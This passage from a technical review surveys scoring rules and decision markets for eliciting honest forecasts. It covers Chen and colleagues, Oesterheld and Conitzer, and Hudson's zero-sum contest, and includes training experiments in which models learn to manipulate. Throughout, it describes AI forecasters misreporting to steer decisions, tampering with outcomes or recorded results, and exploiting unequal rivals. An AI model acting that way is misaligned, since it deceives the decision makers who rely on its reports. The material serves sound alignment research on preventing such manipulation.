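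*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant usually picks the same question, students will neglect the others. To keep students working on all of them, the assistant must give every question some chance of being graded and divide the mark for the graded question by that chance.

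A decision maker who wants strict honesty about every action must choose at random, because no score can reward a true forecast about an action that will never be taken. Chen and colleagues also prove that the part of the score that depends on the outcome must grow in inverse proportion to the action's probability. They find a small exception for a single forecaster, though they doubt it is useful in practice. The decision maker may rule out an action after certain forecasts, as long as arbitrarily close to each of these there is a forecast after which every action has some chance.

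### The price of testing everything

If the client hires the weaker contractor 1% of the time, it has to multiply the score by 100 when it does. An honest forecaster who gave that contractor a 25% chance of opening the bridge on time would then score −139 if it did. At this hiring rate, the honest forecaster's score typically varies by about 7.3 from one decision to the next, over 30 times the penalty for the lie. If the client were equally likely to hire either contractor, the score would vary by about 0.7. The rule guarantees honesty only from forecasters who care about their average score, and anyone judging a forecaster by its record would need a very long record.

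The same problem would affect an AI system that learns from its scores. If a developer gives an action a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen, a thousand training decisions will almost certainly not include it, and the system will never receive the large penalty that is supposed to discourage dishonest forecasts.

The decision maker also has to know the exact chance of choosing each action. Suppose the client divides the score by 10% for the less favoured contractor but hires that contractor only 2% of the time. The honest forecaster then expects a score of −0.867 and the lying one −0.796, so lying is again the better strategy. A decision maker who doesn't know the chances would need an unbiased estimate of the weights, and Boeken and colleagues write that it is unclear whether one exists.

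The hardest condition to meet is that the decision maker must actually take bad actions sometimes. In the intensive care example, where extra care cuts the risk of dying from 90% to 20%, a hospital that withheld it from one in a hundred patients would expect 70 more deaths for every 10,000 patients. Chen and colleagues concede that even in ordinary business, nobody would believe a manager who promised to sometimes hire the slower developer. If the forecaster expects the manager to back out whenever the draw picks the slower developer, that developer's chance of being hired is effectively zero, and the forecaster has the same reason to lie as before.

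The 2014 paper points out that the decision maker needn't announce the chances of each action in advance. It can read the forecasts first, then give each action any chance above zero and weight the scores to match, as long as the forecaster trusts that no action will be ruled out. Randomising only among acceptable actions would be easier to promise, but a single forecaster could then lie to get a good action excluded.

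The weights also don't stop a forecaster from interfering with the event. Because the expected score is a sum over all the actions, the forecaster gains from making the outcome of any action more predictable. If it could make sure the weaker contractor was late, its expected score would rise by 0.562, even if the client hired that contractor only 1% of the time.

### Decision markets

Chen and colleagues designed the weighted score mainly for decision markets, which Hanson proposed in 1999. The decision maker opens one prediction market for each action, takes the action whose market looks best, and cancels all trades in the other markets. The cancelled trades create the same problem as the untested forecasts.

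In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The markets give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader knows that solar's true chance is one-third. If the trader corrects the solar price, the company chooses wind, cancels the solar market, and pays the trader nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 under the paper's quadratic score.

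With weighted scores, the trader expects to gain 2/9 for correcting the solar price, whichever investment the company makes. The trader would now lose 0.32 on average by making the false claim about wind, and so has no reason to make it. As in ordinary prediction markets, this guarantee applies to one trade at a time, and someone who trades repeatedly may still gain by misleading others. According to the 2014 paper, nobody had yet shown when the market would gather all the traders' information if their clues about one action also give information about another.

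The sponsor's possible losses have no upper limit if the probability of choosing an action can be arbitrarily close to zero. Chen and colleagues therefore derive the smallest probabilities that a given budget allows. Each action's minimum probability is the most the sponsor could owe for it before weighting, divided by the budget. The sponsor then adds the remaining probability to the action it prefers.

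Suppose the client opens both contractor markets at 50%, pays $1,000 per point of log score, and sees final prices of 50% and 25%. Before weighting, it would owe at most $405 on the weaker contractor, if that contractor finished late. To keep the weighted payment within a $10,000 budget, the client must hire the weaker contractor at least 4.1% of the time, which lowers the overall chance of an on-time bridge from 50% to about 49%. A $100,000 budget would cut that minimum to 0.4%. With the $10,000 budget, traders would also owe the client about $17,000 if the weaker contractor got the job and finished on time.

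Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, deal with traders' debts by making traders pay in advance. Traders buy securities that pay out only if the decision maker takes a particular action and a particular outcome follows. The payout is one dollar divided by the probability of the action being taken. If the weaker contractor has a 10% chance of getting the job, a security that he will get it and finish on time pays $10. A trader who believes he has a 25% chance of finishing on time if hired would value the security at 25 cents. At that price, the trader would expect to lose the 25 cents 97.5% of the time and make $9.75 otherwise.

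Wang and Pfeiffer prove that traders' expected profits are the same as with weighted scores. The actual payments are distributed differently because the client keeps the money traders spent on actions it did not take, whereas Hanson's design refunds that money.

There is less evidence than theory on how people behave in such markets. Wang and Pfeiffer mention several empirical studies of decision markets, many of which had participants trade securities, but no experiment had compared securities with direct scoring. Jian and Sami compared the two formats in ordinary prediction markets in the laboratory and found that they performed similarly. That comparison could not show whether people stay honest when a rare draw multiplies their gains and losses by a hundred.

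### Selling the forecaster a share

The other repair lets the decision maker always take the best action. Chen and colleagues (2014) suggest asking a single expert for a recommendation and paying it a percentage of the profit. A forecaster that gets a bonus if a bridge is finished on time has a 50% chance of earning it if the client hires the better contractor and a 25% chance otherwise, so it recommends the better contractor. But the bonus alone gives it no reason to report the 50% chance accurately, since any forecast that leads to the same choice earns the same amount.

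In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out how much more a decision maker can get a single forecaster to reveal. They show that every suitable score amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the project, each of which pays y, the value of the outcome to the decision maker. If the price rises with each share sold, the forecaster keeps buying until the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth.

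In the simplest version, the price starts at zero and always equals the number of shares already bought. A forecaster who buys m shares, or any fraction of one, ends up with

m × y − m²/2

The forecaster's expected profit is greatest when m, the number of shares it buys, equals the expected value of y, so the purchase reveals that value. Let y be 1 if the bridge is on time and 0 if it is late. The forecaster buys half a share if it recommends the better contractor, for an expected profit of 0.125, and a quarter of a share if it recommends the weaker one, for an expected profit of 0.031. It therefore recommends the better contractor and honestly reports a 50% chance that the bridge will be on time. With two outcomes, the formula is the Brier score plus one point for success, all divided by two.

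In the intensive care example, let y be 1 if the patient survives. A forecaster who tells the truth, so that the hospital gives extra care, expects a score of 0.32, while one who tricks the hospital into withholding care expects 0.005.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from marginal cases, a decision maker can't strictly reward a forecaster for revealing anything about the recommended action's outcome beyond its expected value. Suppose one project returns $1 million for certain, and another returns either $2 million or nothing with equal chances, so their expected values are equal. If an honest forecast of the safe project earned even slightly more, the forecaster would still recommend it when the risky project was slightly better. So honest forecasts of both must earn the same on average, which leaves no reward for saying how risky the recommended project is.

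Ignoring this limit can give the forecaster a strong incentive to recommend a bad action. In one of their examples, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. With ten possible outcomes and a version of the Brier score that is never negative on average for an honest report, the forecaster expects a score ten times as high for recommending the bad action as for recommending the best one.

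As an exception to the limit, Chen and colleagues show that a score can elicit the full forecast if the decision maker's preferences correspond to a strictly convex function of the probabilities. Such preferences are unusual, and someone who wants the highest expected value does not have them. A client who wanted a predictable result for its own sake would have them, and could use the Brier score as it stands.

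The same limits apply when there are several forecasters, unless some of them can settle part of the question conclusively. Nobody may bet on the project's failure by selling shares short, because they would then gain from recommending a bad action. A forecaster who discovers that both contractors have a 90% chance of success can expect to earn 0.405, while one who discovers that both have a 10% chance can expect only 0.005, although the discoveries may be equally useful. Two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected values must also earn the same reward, even if only one changes the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying more to forecasters whose information is likely to be valuable, and setting the amount before seeing the information.

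### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues found in 2025 that a decision maker can get an honest forecast of the full distribution for the chosen action if it knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some number Δ. The decision maker pays the forecaster the value of the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus Δ times an accuracy score from 0 to 1. Greater accuracy can then never make up for recommending a worse action.

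Suppose the client knows that the contractors' chances of finishing the bridge on time differ by more than 20 percentage points. It pays 1 for an on-time bridge, plus 0.2 × (1 − the squared error of the forecast).

| Report | Contractor hired | Expected value | Expected accuracy payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (50% and 25%) | Better | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.650 |
| 60% and 25% | Better | 0.500 | 0.148 | 0.648 |
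| 20% and 25% | Weaker | 0.250 | 0.1625 | 0.4125 |

The forecaster loses 0.2375 by steering the client to the weaker contractor, and 0.002 by overstating the better contractor's chance by ten percentage points. With two possible outcomes, as here, the share formula already works without a known margin. The added score is useful when there are more than two possible outcomes.

Suppose one project is certain to be worth 0.5, and another has a 55% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. The risky project is worth 0.05 more on average. If the client wrongly assumes a margin Δ of 0.3, an honest forecaster expects a reward of 0.776 for recommending the risky project and 0.8 for the safe one, so it recommends the worse project. With Δ at 0.04, it expects 0.580 for the risky project and 0.540 for the safe one, so it recommends the better one. But a ten-percentage-point error in the forecast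 then reduces its expected reward by only 0.0004.

This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, which relies on cases where two actions are almost equally good, because knowing the margin rules those cases out. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a decision maker might be able to assume a margin for high-risk, high-reward choices, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. Many clients who need a forecaster to compare their options will have no good basis for assuming one.

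### Who decides what the result is worth

Paying for results requires someone to put a value on them, which Hudson wants to avoid. One argument for avoiding this is that clients who could write down everything they want could train an AI system to pursue it directly and would hardly need forecasts.

Payment by result also rewards tampering with the reported value. If the forecaster could get the client to record any late bridge as on time, its expected profit under the share formula would rise from 0.125 to 0.5 without any improvement to the bridge. A forecaster paid for accuracy could also gain by making the record match its forecast. But an accuracy score rewards false records of failure and success equally, while a share of the result rewards only false records that make the result look better than it is.

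The client does not have to write down in advance a complete formula for valuing outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer's score uses only the value of the outcome that occurs, so the client can wait for that outcome and then judge it. If 20 yes-or-no features describe each outcome, the client values one combination instead of more than a million. The forecaster still has to anticipate this judgement.

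Judging the result afterwards makes the client's task easier but doesn't prevent tampering. The forecaster still gains from anything that improves the client's eventual opinion, including a bridge whose cracks appear only after the client has paid. The risk depends on how much the forecaster can do besides answer questions and how much the client can check before paying.

### Forecasters with a stake in success

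A forecaster with shares still has a reason to influence the event, but only in the direction the decision maker values. Raising the bridge's chance from 50% to 90% increases the forecaster's expected profit from 0.125 to 0.405, while sabotage that cuts the chance to 10% reduces it to 0.005.

The forecaster may not stay honest if its forecast affects the outcome directly. In the bank-run example, suppose the newspaper sells its forecaster shares that pay 1 if the bank survives. The forecaster now prefers a calm public, but it does best by reporting a 2% chance of a run when the true chance is about 8%. Understating the danger keeps the true chance slightly below the 10% that an honest forecast would produce.

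In 2009, before most of this work on decisions, Shi and colleagues studied forecasters who can act on the events they predict. They warn that a prediction market on terrorist attacks may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may encourage sabotage. Under their "principal-aligned" scores, forecasters gain nothing from harmful acts. The 2014 paper notes that these scores are similar in spirit to paying for a recommendation, except that Shi and colleagues' forecasters can change the outcome themselves instead of only advising.

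The share formula helps show why the worst-case cost of this protection grows with the number of forecasters, which Shi and colleagues call overpayment. If ten forecasters all know that the bridge has a 50% chance and the client sells shares to each separately, their expected profits total 1.25. A market using the same score and opening at 0% would pay only 0.125 in total, because the first trader to move the price to 50% would earn the full amount and the others would have nothing to add.

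The cheaper market works by letting traders correct one another, but this also makes it dangerous. A trader who lowers the price from 50% to 40% gains 0.045 if the bridge is late and loses 0.055 if it is on time, so the trader has a reason to delay it. Selling to each forecaster separately removes that reason, but the client then pays ten times for the same knowledge. Shi and colleagues also consider cases where the payer's preferences are uncertain or where forecasters can take only some actions. These cases allow more kinds of score, but a similar overpayment result still holds.

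## Zero-sum competition over conditional forecasts

To get honest forecasts about both contractors from a single forecaster, the client had to hire the weaker contractor occasionally or pay for results. A client with two or more forecasters who know the same things can avoid both. Hudson and co-authors posted the idea online in 2023, and Hudson developed it into a paper in 2024. The forecasters report on every action, and are then scored against each other, under a zero-sum rule, on their forecasts for the action that the decision maker takes. This lets the decision maker always take the best action, which the impossibility theorem rules out for a single forecaster with a symmetric score.

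### How the contest works

Each forecaster states how likely each outcome would be under each action. For each action, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast anyone gave, then takes the action that looks best according to those forecasts. The forecasters know this rule in advance. Once the outcome is known, only forecasts for the action taken are scored. Each forecaster receives its own proper score minus the average of its rivals' scores.

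As with ordinary forecasts, the entropy cancels, so honest forecasters all expect a score of zero whether the action's outcome is easy or hard to predict. A forecaster with honest rivals therefore gains nothing by steering the decision maker towards an action with a predictable outcome.

In the contractor example, with chances of 50% and 25%, a single forecaster gained 0.131 under the plain log score by reporting 20% for the better contractor. The table shows the results when two forecasters, A and B, compete. Each pair of figures gives the forecasts for the better and the weaker contractor.

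| A's forecasts | B's forecasts | Contractor hired | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | Better | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | Better | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | Weaker | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | Weaker | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | Weaker | 0 | 0 |

If only A understates the better contractor's chance, the client relies on B's forecast of 50% and hires that contractor anyway. A's false forecast is then scored, and A loses 0.223. If both forecasters tell this lie, the client hires the weaker contractor and the forecasters tie. But either could then gain 0.223 by telling the truth, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. Exaggerating the weaker contractor's chance is not an equilibrium either. If both forecasters report 60% for him, either can gain 0.253 by switching to 25%, because the other's 60% still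 gets him hired.

The contest also removes the reward for misreporting in the intensive care example. Under the Brier score, a single forecaster gained 0.07 by falsely reporting a 95% risk of death with extra care. If a rival reports the true 20%, the hospital gives the care and the forecaster who reported 95% loses 0.5625.

### Why the best action wins

Hudson proves that these cases are typical. Hudson assumes that every forecaster knows the true chances and that the decision maker has a way to break ties, then examines which equilibria are possible.

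In any equilibrium, every forecaster expects a score of exactly zero. A forecaster who tells the truth about every action makes no error on whichever action the decision maker takes, so it expects at least zero. Anyone who expected less would switch to the truth, and since the scores sum to zero, nobody can expect more.

Suppose a forecast makes an action look better than the best action really is. The decision maker will then choose an action whose forecast is exaggerated. Any forecaster other than the one who exaggerated most could tell the truth about that action without changing the decision, because the decision maker relies on the exaggerated forecast. That forecaster would make no error while at least one rival did, so its expected score would be above zero. The forecasts therefore can't have been an equilibrium.

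Now suppose that a forecaster makes the best action look worse than it is. Any other forecaster could report the truth about it, and the decision maker would believe that report because it is more favourable. The previous step showed that no other action looks better than the best action truly is, so the decision maker would take the best action. The truthful forecaster would again expect more than zero, so this can't be an equilibrium either.

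That leaves only equilibria in which every forecaster is honest about the best action and the decision maker takes it. At least one always exists, because no forecaster can expect to score above zero against rivals who are honest about every action. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about the other actions, so the contest is quasi-strictly proper.

### Which forecast to believe

The zero-sum score alone would not be enough to ensure honest forecasts. Suppose the client based the decision only on forecaster A's forecasts and used B's to calculate the scores. If A reported 20% and 25%, the client would hire the weaker contractor and both forecasters would score zero. A would gain nothing by telling the truth, and B, who had reported honestly, could not change the client's choice. The score makes A indifferent between the contractors, but B also needs a way to get A's false forecast tested.

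Scott Garrabrant describes a similar failure in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. An agent chooses between a payoff of 5 and a payoff of 10 by consulting an internal betting market. A trader with most of the market's wealth bets that taking the 10 would turn out badly, so the agent takes the 5. Because the agent didn't take the 10, the bet is void, and the trader loses nothing and can make it again.

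The decision-maker can prevent this by believing the favourable forecast, because one truthful forecaster is then enough to get the best action taken. Some learning algorithms similarly treat a rarely tried option as being as good as it could plausibly be, which leads them to try it and correct the estimate if it is too high.

But a decision maker may find it hard to follow this rule. If one forecaster gives a bridge design a 95% chance of standing and the other gives it 5%, the client must act on the 95% under the rule. Forecasters with the same knowledge should never disagree like this in equilibrium, but a client who saw such a disagreement would be reluctant to ignore the lower forecast. With two forecasters, the rule also discards half the forecasts. Hudson therefore considers several alternatives, and the next table shows how each treats A's lie when B is honest.

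| Whose forecast the client uses | Contractor hired | A's expected score after reporting 20% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's | Weaker | 0 |
| The more favourable one for each action | Better | −0.223 |
| The average of the two | Better | −0.223 |
| That of one forecaster, picked at random | Either, with equal chance | −0.112 |
| Whichever action they disagree about | Better | −0.223 |

Averaging uses all the forecasts. Hudson proves that it works for two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences satisfy independence, which means that mixing two forecasts with the same third one must not reverse the preference between them. Anyone who maximises an expected value meets this condition.

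With three or more forecasters, one truthful report may not move the average far enough to change the client's choice. Suppose one contractor has a 90% chance and the other 60%, and three forecasters all report 5% and 60%. If one forecaster switched to 100% for the better contractor and 0% for the other, the averages would be only 36.7% and 40%. The client would still hire the worse contractor, so no forecaster gains by correcting the lie alone. If two forecasters told the truth together, the averages would be 61.7% and 60%, the client would hire the better contractor, and each of the two would gain 1.188 under the log score at the third's expense. Hudson shows that averaging works for any number of forecasters if groups can coordinate like this.

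A forecaster with an outside interest can also exploit averaging more easily. Suppose the weaker contractor bribes A. If the client averages the forecasts, A can report 0% for the better contractor and 26% for the weaker one. With an honest B, the averages are 25% and 25.5%, so the weaker contractor gets the job. A's forecast for the better contractor is never scored, and its small exaggeration about the weaker one lowers its expected score by only 0.0003. If the client instead believes the more favourable forecast for each contractor, A has to claim more than 50% for the weaker one, which lowers its expected score by at least 0.131. A large enough bribe would still work, but it would have to be much larger than under averaging.

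*Beyond Self-Resolution* gives a general condition under which an adviser stays honest despite such interests. The expected payment the adviser loses by lying must exceed its stake in the decision plus 2Lε. Here ε is how far the adviser's own report can shift the probabilities of the recorded result that determines its pay, and L is how much its pay depends on that result. Under the Brier score, claiming 50% for the weaker contractor lowers a forecaster's expected pay by 0.0625, and its relative pay differs by at most 2 between a recorded "on time" and a recorded "late", so L is at most 2. A forecaster with no stake in the decision would therefore have no reason to make that claim if its report could shift the probability of the recorded result by less than about 1.6 percentage points.

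A client who believes one forecaster at random also takes the best action in every equilibrium, without needing the favourable reading or the independence condition. But if one forecaster is lying or mistaken, the client follows it half the time. The 2024 version of the paper also combines this idea with averaging. The client normally uses the average but leaves each forecaster out with a small probability. If these exclusions are independent, a truthful forecaster always has some chance of being the only one the client hears.

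The most ambitious alternative is to take an action the forecasters disagree about, if there is one, and otherwise the action that looks best. Hudson proves that this rule makes honesty about every action strictly best for the forecasters. If they agree on a false forecast, either can profit by reporting a different one, since the disagreement itself gets the action taken. In equilibrium the forecasters agree, so the decision maker takes the best action. But the proof assumes that they all know the exact truth. If A reports 25% for the weaker contractor and B reports 26%, while both report 50% for the better one, the client has to hire the weaker contractor. If the forecasters disagree slightly about every action, the choice does not depend on what the client wants.

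Small errors do much less harm under the other rules. If every forecast is within five percentage points of the truth, a client who relies on either the more favourable forecast or the average will choose a contractor whose true chance is within ten points of the best.

### Why the score has to be zero-sum

Adding a second forecaster doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose both receive the plain log score and the client believes the more favourable forecast. If both report 20% for the better contractor, the client hires the weaker one and each forecaster has an expected score of −0.562. A forecaster that switched to the truth would get the better contractor hired but lower its own expected score to −0.693, so neither has a reason to correct the lie.

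Hudson proves that only one kind of symmetric score can, with a suitable decision rule, lead to the best action in every equilibrium and strictly reward honesty about whichever action the decision maker takes. That score is a forecaster's own proper score minus its rivals' average, possibly plus an amount that depends only on the rivals' reports. Without the condition about strict rewards, a designer could make exceptions for combinations of reports that never occur in equilibrium. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident and will have to build this score in deliberately.

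The theorem allows a flat fee, but it does not allow the client to pay for improvements on an outside starting forecast, as sponsors of prediction markets do. If the starting forecast is 50% for both contractors, an honest forecaster expects to gain nothing over it when the client hires the better contractor, and 0.131 when the client hires the weaker one. The subsidy therefore makes the forecaster prefer the contractor for whom the starting forecast was further off.

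This matters for Hanson's decision markets, which closely resemble Hudson's contest but usually have a sponsor. Suppose the markets open at 50% for the better contractor and 60% for the weaker one. If a trader corrects the 60% to 25%, the client hires the better contractor and the trade is cancelled. If the trader lowers it only to 51%, the weaker contractor still has the higher price, and the trader expects to earn 0.112. Later traders face the same choice, so that price stays above 50% and the client hires the weaker contractor.

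### Searching through many actions

Hudson shows that a decision maker can find the best action in a long list of detailed actions without a forecast for each one, by repeatedly splitting the list in half. At each step, the forecasters say what will happen if the decision maker picks something from one half and what will happen if it picks something from the other. The search then continues inside the chosen half. The professor choosing among 200 dishes needs eight comparisons, or 16 forecasts from each forecaster. A project with a little over a million possible plans needs 20 comparisons.

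Early forecasts now influence later choices, so the proof works backwards from the last comparison, which is between two single actions. By the main theorem, the better one is chosen. In the comparison before it, everyone can therefore treat each half as equivalent to its best action. Suppose four contractors have chances of 50%, 25%, 40% and 30%, and the client first compares the first two with the last two. The correct forecasts are 50% and 40%, because the client would end up hiring the better contractor from whichever pair is chosen. The same argument applies to every earlier comparison.

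The professor could also split the options by adding detail, choosing a cuisine, then a restaurant and then a dish. The order of the splits doesn't affect the result if the professor always takes the best option, but it can if the professor chooses partly at random. The forecasters also mustn't receive a fee for each comparison, since they could then gain by steering the professor towards the half that takes longer to search.

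In principle, one comparison is enough to choose a dish. The professor asks a forecaster to predict which dish the professor will finally choose, and rewards the prediction using an ordinary accuracy score. The competing forecasters then compare that dish with "anything else on the list". If the prediction was right, the named dish wins and the search ends. The forecaster who names the dish should probably not also compete, since it would benefit from that dish winning.

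These results cover the number of comparisons the decision maker must make but leave out the forecasters' work. To predict what will happen if the professor picks "anything else", for example, a forecaster has to work out which of the other 199 dishes is best.

### Randomising only among acceptable actions

Some decision makers also want honest forecasts for actions they don't expect to take. Chen and colleagues' approach, which uses one forecaster, requires the decision maker to give every action some chance of being chosen, including terrible ones. Competition between forecasters lets the decision maker limit these chances to actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth.

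Suppose three contractors have a 50%, 45% and 5% chance of opening the bridge on time. The client always believes the more favourable forecast. It hires the contractor with the best forecast 98% of the time, and in the other 2% it hires another whose forecast is within ten percentage points of the best, if there is one. The client will then get honest forecasts for the contractors at 50% and 45%, and it will never hire the one at 5%. The overall chance of the bridge opening on time falls only from 50% to 49.9%.

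A single forecaster could have lied to get the 45% contractor ruled out. Under zero-sum competition, a rival who reports 45% keeps that contractor on the list, and the liar loses points whenever the client hires him. The client also doesn't need to divide the score by the probability of each action, or even know those probabilities exactly, because no forecaster gains by changing them. In equilibrium, every forecaster expects a score of zero from each action that has any chance of being chosen.

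Hudson's proof needs three conditions on how the decision maker randomises. Improving an action's forecast must not rule that action out, worsening it must not rule out a different action, and changing the forecast for an action that stays ruled out must not affect the other actions' probabilities. Under these conditions, the decision maker ends up choosing each action with the same probability as it would if it knew the truth.

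However, the reward for honesty about a rarely chosen action is small. If the client hires the 45% contractor 2% of the time, a ten-point error in his forecast worsens a forecaster's Brier score by only 0.0002 on average. An AI system learning from its scores would need many decisions to detect such a small difference. For the contractor the client never hires, the forecasts show that he is unacceptable but needn't give his exact chance.

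Garrabrant raises another problem with random tests. An action chosen at random may have different results from the same action chosen deliberately, partly because other people may find one easier to predict than the other. A contractor who learns that he was chosen by lottery might also work less hard than one hired on merit.

### What the rejected forecasts still reveal

Even if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, a forecaster can lie only so far about the other actions, because rivals can exploit a very bad forecast. In the original example, suppose A's forecast for the weaker contractor is badly wrong. B can get him hired by reporting slightly more than 50% for him. B's forecast is then wrong too, but B gains if A's is worse.

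Under the log score, B's exaggeration lowers B's score by 0.131, so B gains from it only if A's error would lower A's score by more than that. Forecasts for a contractor whose true chance is 25% can therefore be anywhere between about 8% and 50%. Under the Brier score, they can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. The limits are much tighter for an action that is nearly as good as the best one. If the weaker contractor's true chance were 49%, Brier forecasts for him would have to be between 48% and 50%.

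A decision maker who compares expected values also gets tighter limits on lying by forecasters if some action could, however improbably, have an extremely good outcome. Suppose that outcome is worth a thousand times as much as an ordinary success. A rival who gives it a probability of one in a thousand raises the action's expected value by the value of an ordinary success, and loses only about 0.001 under the log score. The rival can therefore get almost any action taken with little loss of score, which makes it risky for anyone to lie about that action.

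A user who only wants the best decision may not mind these gaps. They matter more to someone who wants to know how much worse the alternatives were. A client who sees 50% and 10% might pay the better contractor a large premium that the true figures, 50% and 25%, would not justify.

### One forecaster recommends and another forecasts

Caspar Oesterheld has questioned whether a decision maker with two equally informed forecasters needs this contest. He suggests that one forecaster recommend an action and receive a payment proportional to how well it turns out, and that the other forecast the outcome of that action and receive an ordinary proper score.

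In the bridge example, rewarding the recommender based on results leads it to name the better contractor. The other forecaster then does best by reporting 50%. This forecaster can't influence the choice because it reports after the recommendation is made.

Unlike Hudson's theorem, this design doesn't require the two experts to know the same things. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which one expert has a 50% chance of learning which action is best, and the other knows the outcome probabilities for every action. If the first expert makes a recommendation, the decision maker follows it, pays that expert based on the outcome, and pays the other for accuracy. If the first expert makes no recommendation, the decision maker follows the second expert's and pays the second expert based on the outcome. Both experts do best by being honest.

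Neither Oesterheld's basic design nor Hudson's contest combines what the forecasters know. Oesterheld suggests that the recommender could also state how valuable it expects the result to be, and the forecaster rewarded for accuracy could see this before making its forecast. Passing information in the other direction is harder. If the forecaster rewarded for accuracy first reports on every action to help the recommender choose, it again has a reason to make the less predictable actions look worse.

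Hudson's main reply is that the contest doesn't require anyone to put a value on outcomes. Oesterheld doubts that this makes the decision maker's task easier, but he accepts that the contest works for a wider range of preferences, a point he credits to a discussion with Johannes Treutlein, one of Hudson's co-authors. Paying a recommender in proportion to the chosen project's value suits a decision maker who wants the highest expected value. But suppose the decision maker cares only about the worst possible outcome, and has to choose between a project certain to be worth 0.5 and one with a 55% chance of being worth 1 and otherwise worth nothing. The recommender would choose the risky project because its expected value is higher. In Hudson's contest, the decision maker sees honest forecasts and can choose the safe project.

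The contest requires the client's preferences to be consistent. If the client prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, or lets an irrelevant third option change its choice between two others, a false forecast for an untaken action might change the decision. The forecasters would have no incentive to make or avoid such a forecast.

In Oesterheld's design, the forecaster paid for accuracy still gains by tampering with the event to make the chosen contractor's result more predictable, but in Hudson's that gain cancels out if the rivals learn of the tampering in time.

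## Training experiments, unequal rivals and collusion

The proofs for zero-sum contests apply to forecasters that know the true chances and maximise their scores. A model in training starts out knowing very little and improves through many small adjustments. Hudson therefore used a small simulated world to test whether zero-sum scores also keep models honest during training.

### A simulated world with manipulation built in

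The world has eight actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers that describe the situation. A neural network with random weights determines the true probability of each outcome, given the situation and the action. A simulated decision maker with random preferences uses the more favourable forecast for each action, then chooses an action by softmax, which gives every action some chance but favours the ones that look best.

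The models train on the log score. At each step, the training program works out how the expected score would change if the forecasts moved slightly. With dₐ as the chance of action a, this change has two parts:

Σ dₐ × (change in the score for a) + Σ (change in dₐ) × (score for a)

The first part rewards accuracy, and the second rewards steering the decision towards actions with high scores. Training usually leaves out the second part, but Hudson deliberately included it so that a model trained without a remedy would learn to manipulate.

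The two contractors show what the second part does. Suppose the client hires each with a chance proportional to e^(10 × forecast). The forecast for the weaker contractor is correct at 25%, but the forecast for the better one is 20% when the truth is 50%. Raising the forecast for the better contractor by one point would add about 0.007 to the expected score through accuracy and subtract about 0.008 by sending more work to the contractor whose forecast is bad. Training therefore lowers that forecast further, to about 6%, and the client then hires the better contractor only about 13% of the time. If the forecast had started at 30%, training would have raised it to about 47%. Hudson describes the same compounding in the experiment, where a worse forecast for an action makes training push the model harder to avoid having that action chosen.

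Hudson compared this with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model's rival is an identical, frozen copy of itself. The two scores are equal for every action, so the steering part is zero and only the reward for accuracy remains. The other uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, so two runs of the same model give somewhat different forecasts. The program adjusts each forecast in turn while holding the other fixed. All the models in the comparison used dropout, so the zero-sum score was the main difference between them.

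| Training score | Accuracy on the chosen action | Accuracy over all actions | Value to the decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log score | Highest | Rises, then drops sharply | Levels off early, at a lower level |
| Relative to an identical copy | Rises, but less | Rises | Keeps rising for longer |
| Relative to a dropout copy | Much the same as with an identical copy | Much the same | Much the same |

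The model trained on the plain score predicted the outcomes of the chosen actions most accurately but was the least useful to the decision maker, so a client who judged the models only by that accuracy would have picked the wrong one. The differences between the plain score and each zero-sum version were statistically significant. The zero-sum models were also slightly more accurate on the chosen action than on the others. Hudson attributes this not to steering but to a tendency for more valuable actions to have more predictable outcomes.

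### Removing manipulation that a model has learned

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate and retrained it in three ways. Two were the zero-sum versions. The third kept the plain score but removed the steering part from the training step, as if the model were learning from historical data.

The identical copy worked about as well as removing the steering part, as expected, since the two produce almost the same adjustments. The dropout copy removed manipulation faster and ended with higher accuracy and more value for the decision maker. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the steering part, but not over the identical copy. So only the dropout version provides evidence that zero-sum training does more than remove the incentive to manipulate.

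Hudson has offered two guesses about why it did better. The first, in the 2024 version of the paper, is that the decision maker tried a wider range of actions during training. The second, in the 2025 version, is that differences between the copies give the more accurate one an incentive to get its action chosen. In the contractor example, suppose one copy gives the better contractor 20% and the other gives him 10%. The true chance is 50%, so the first copy is closer and gains if the client hires him. Under the same softmax rule, this roughly doubles the push to raise its forecast towards 50%.

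The results also changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more competitors, trained the model on historical data first, or let the decision maker choose only among actions with above-median value.

These experiments show that the zero-sum score can withstand a strong, direct incentive to manipulate. Hudson built that incentive in, so the experiments can't measure how often models would learn to manipulate without it.

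The softmax rule also makes the task easier than it would be with a real client, who usually hires one contractor and rarely changes that choice because of a slight change in a forecast. With such a client, small training steps contain no steering part, even under the plain score, but they also can't correct a false forecast that nobody tests. If both copies give the better contractor 20%, either would gain by jumping to 50%, but no small step from 20% improves its score. To correct such a forecast, the developer has to make the model try very different forecasts, or the client has to try different actions.

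### A rival who knows less

The proofs require rivals with equal knowledge because an honest forecaster's expected score equals its rival's error on the action taken. If the rival's errors differ between actions, the forecaster prefers the action its rival is most wrong about.

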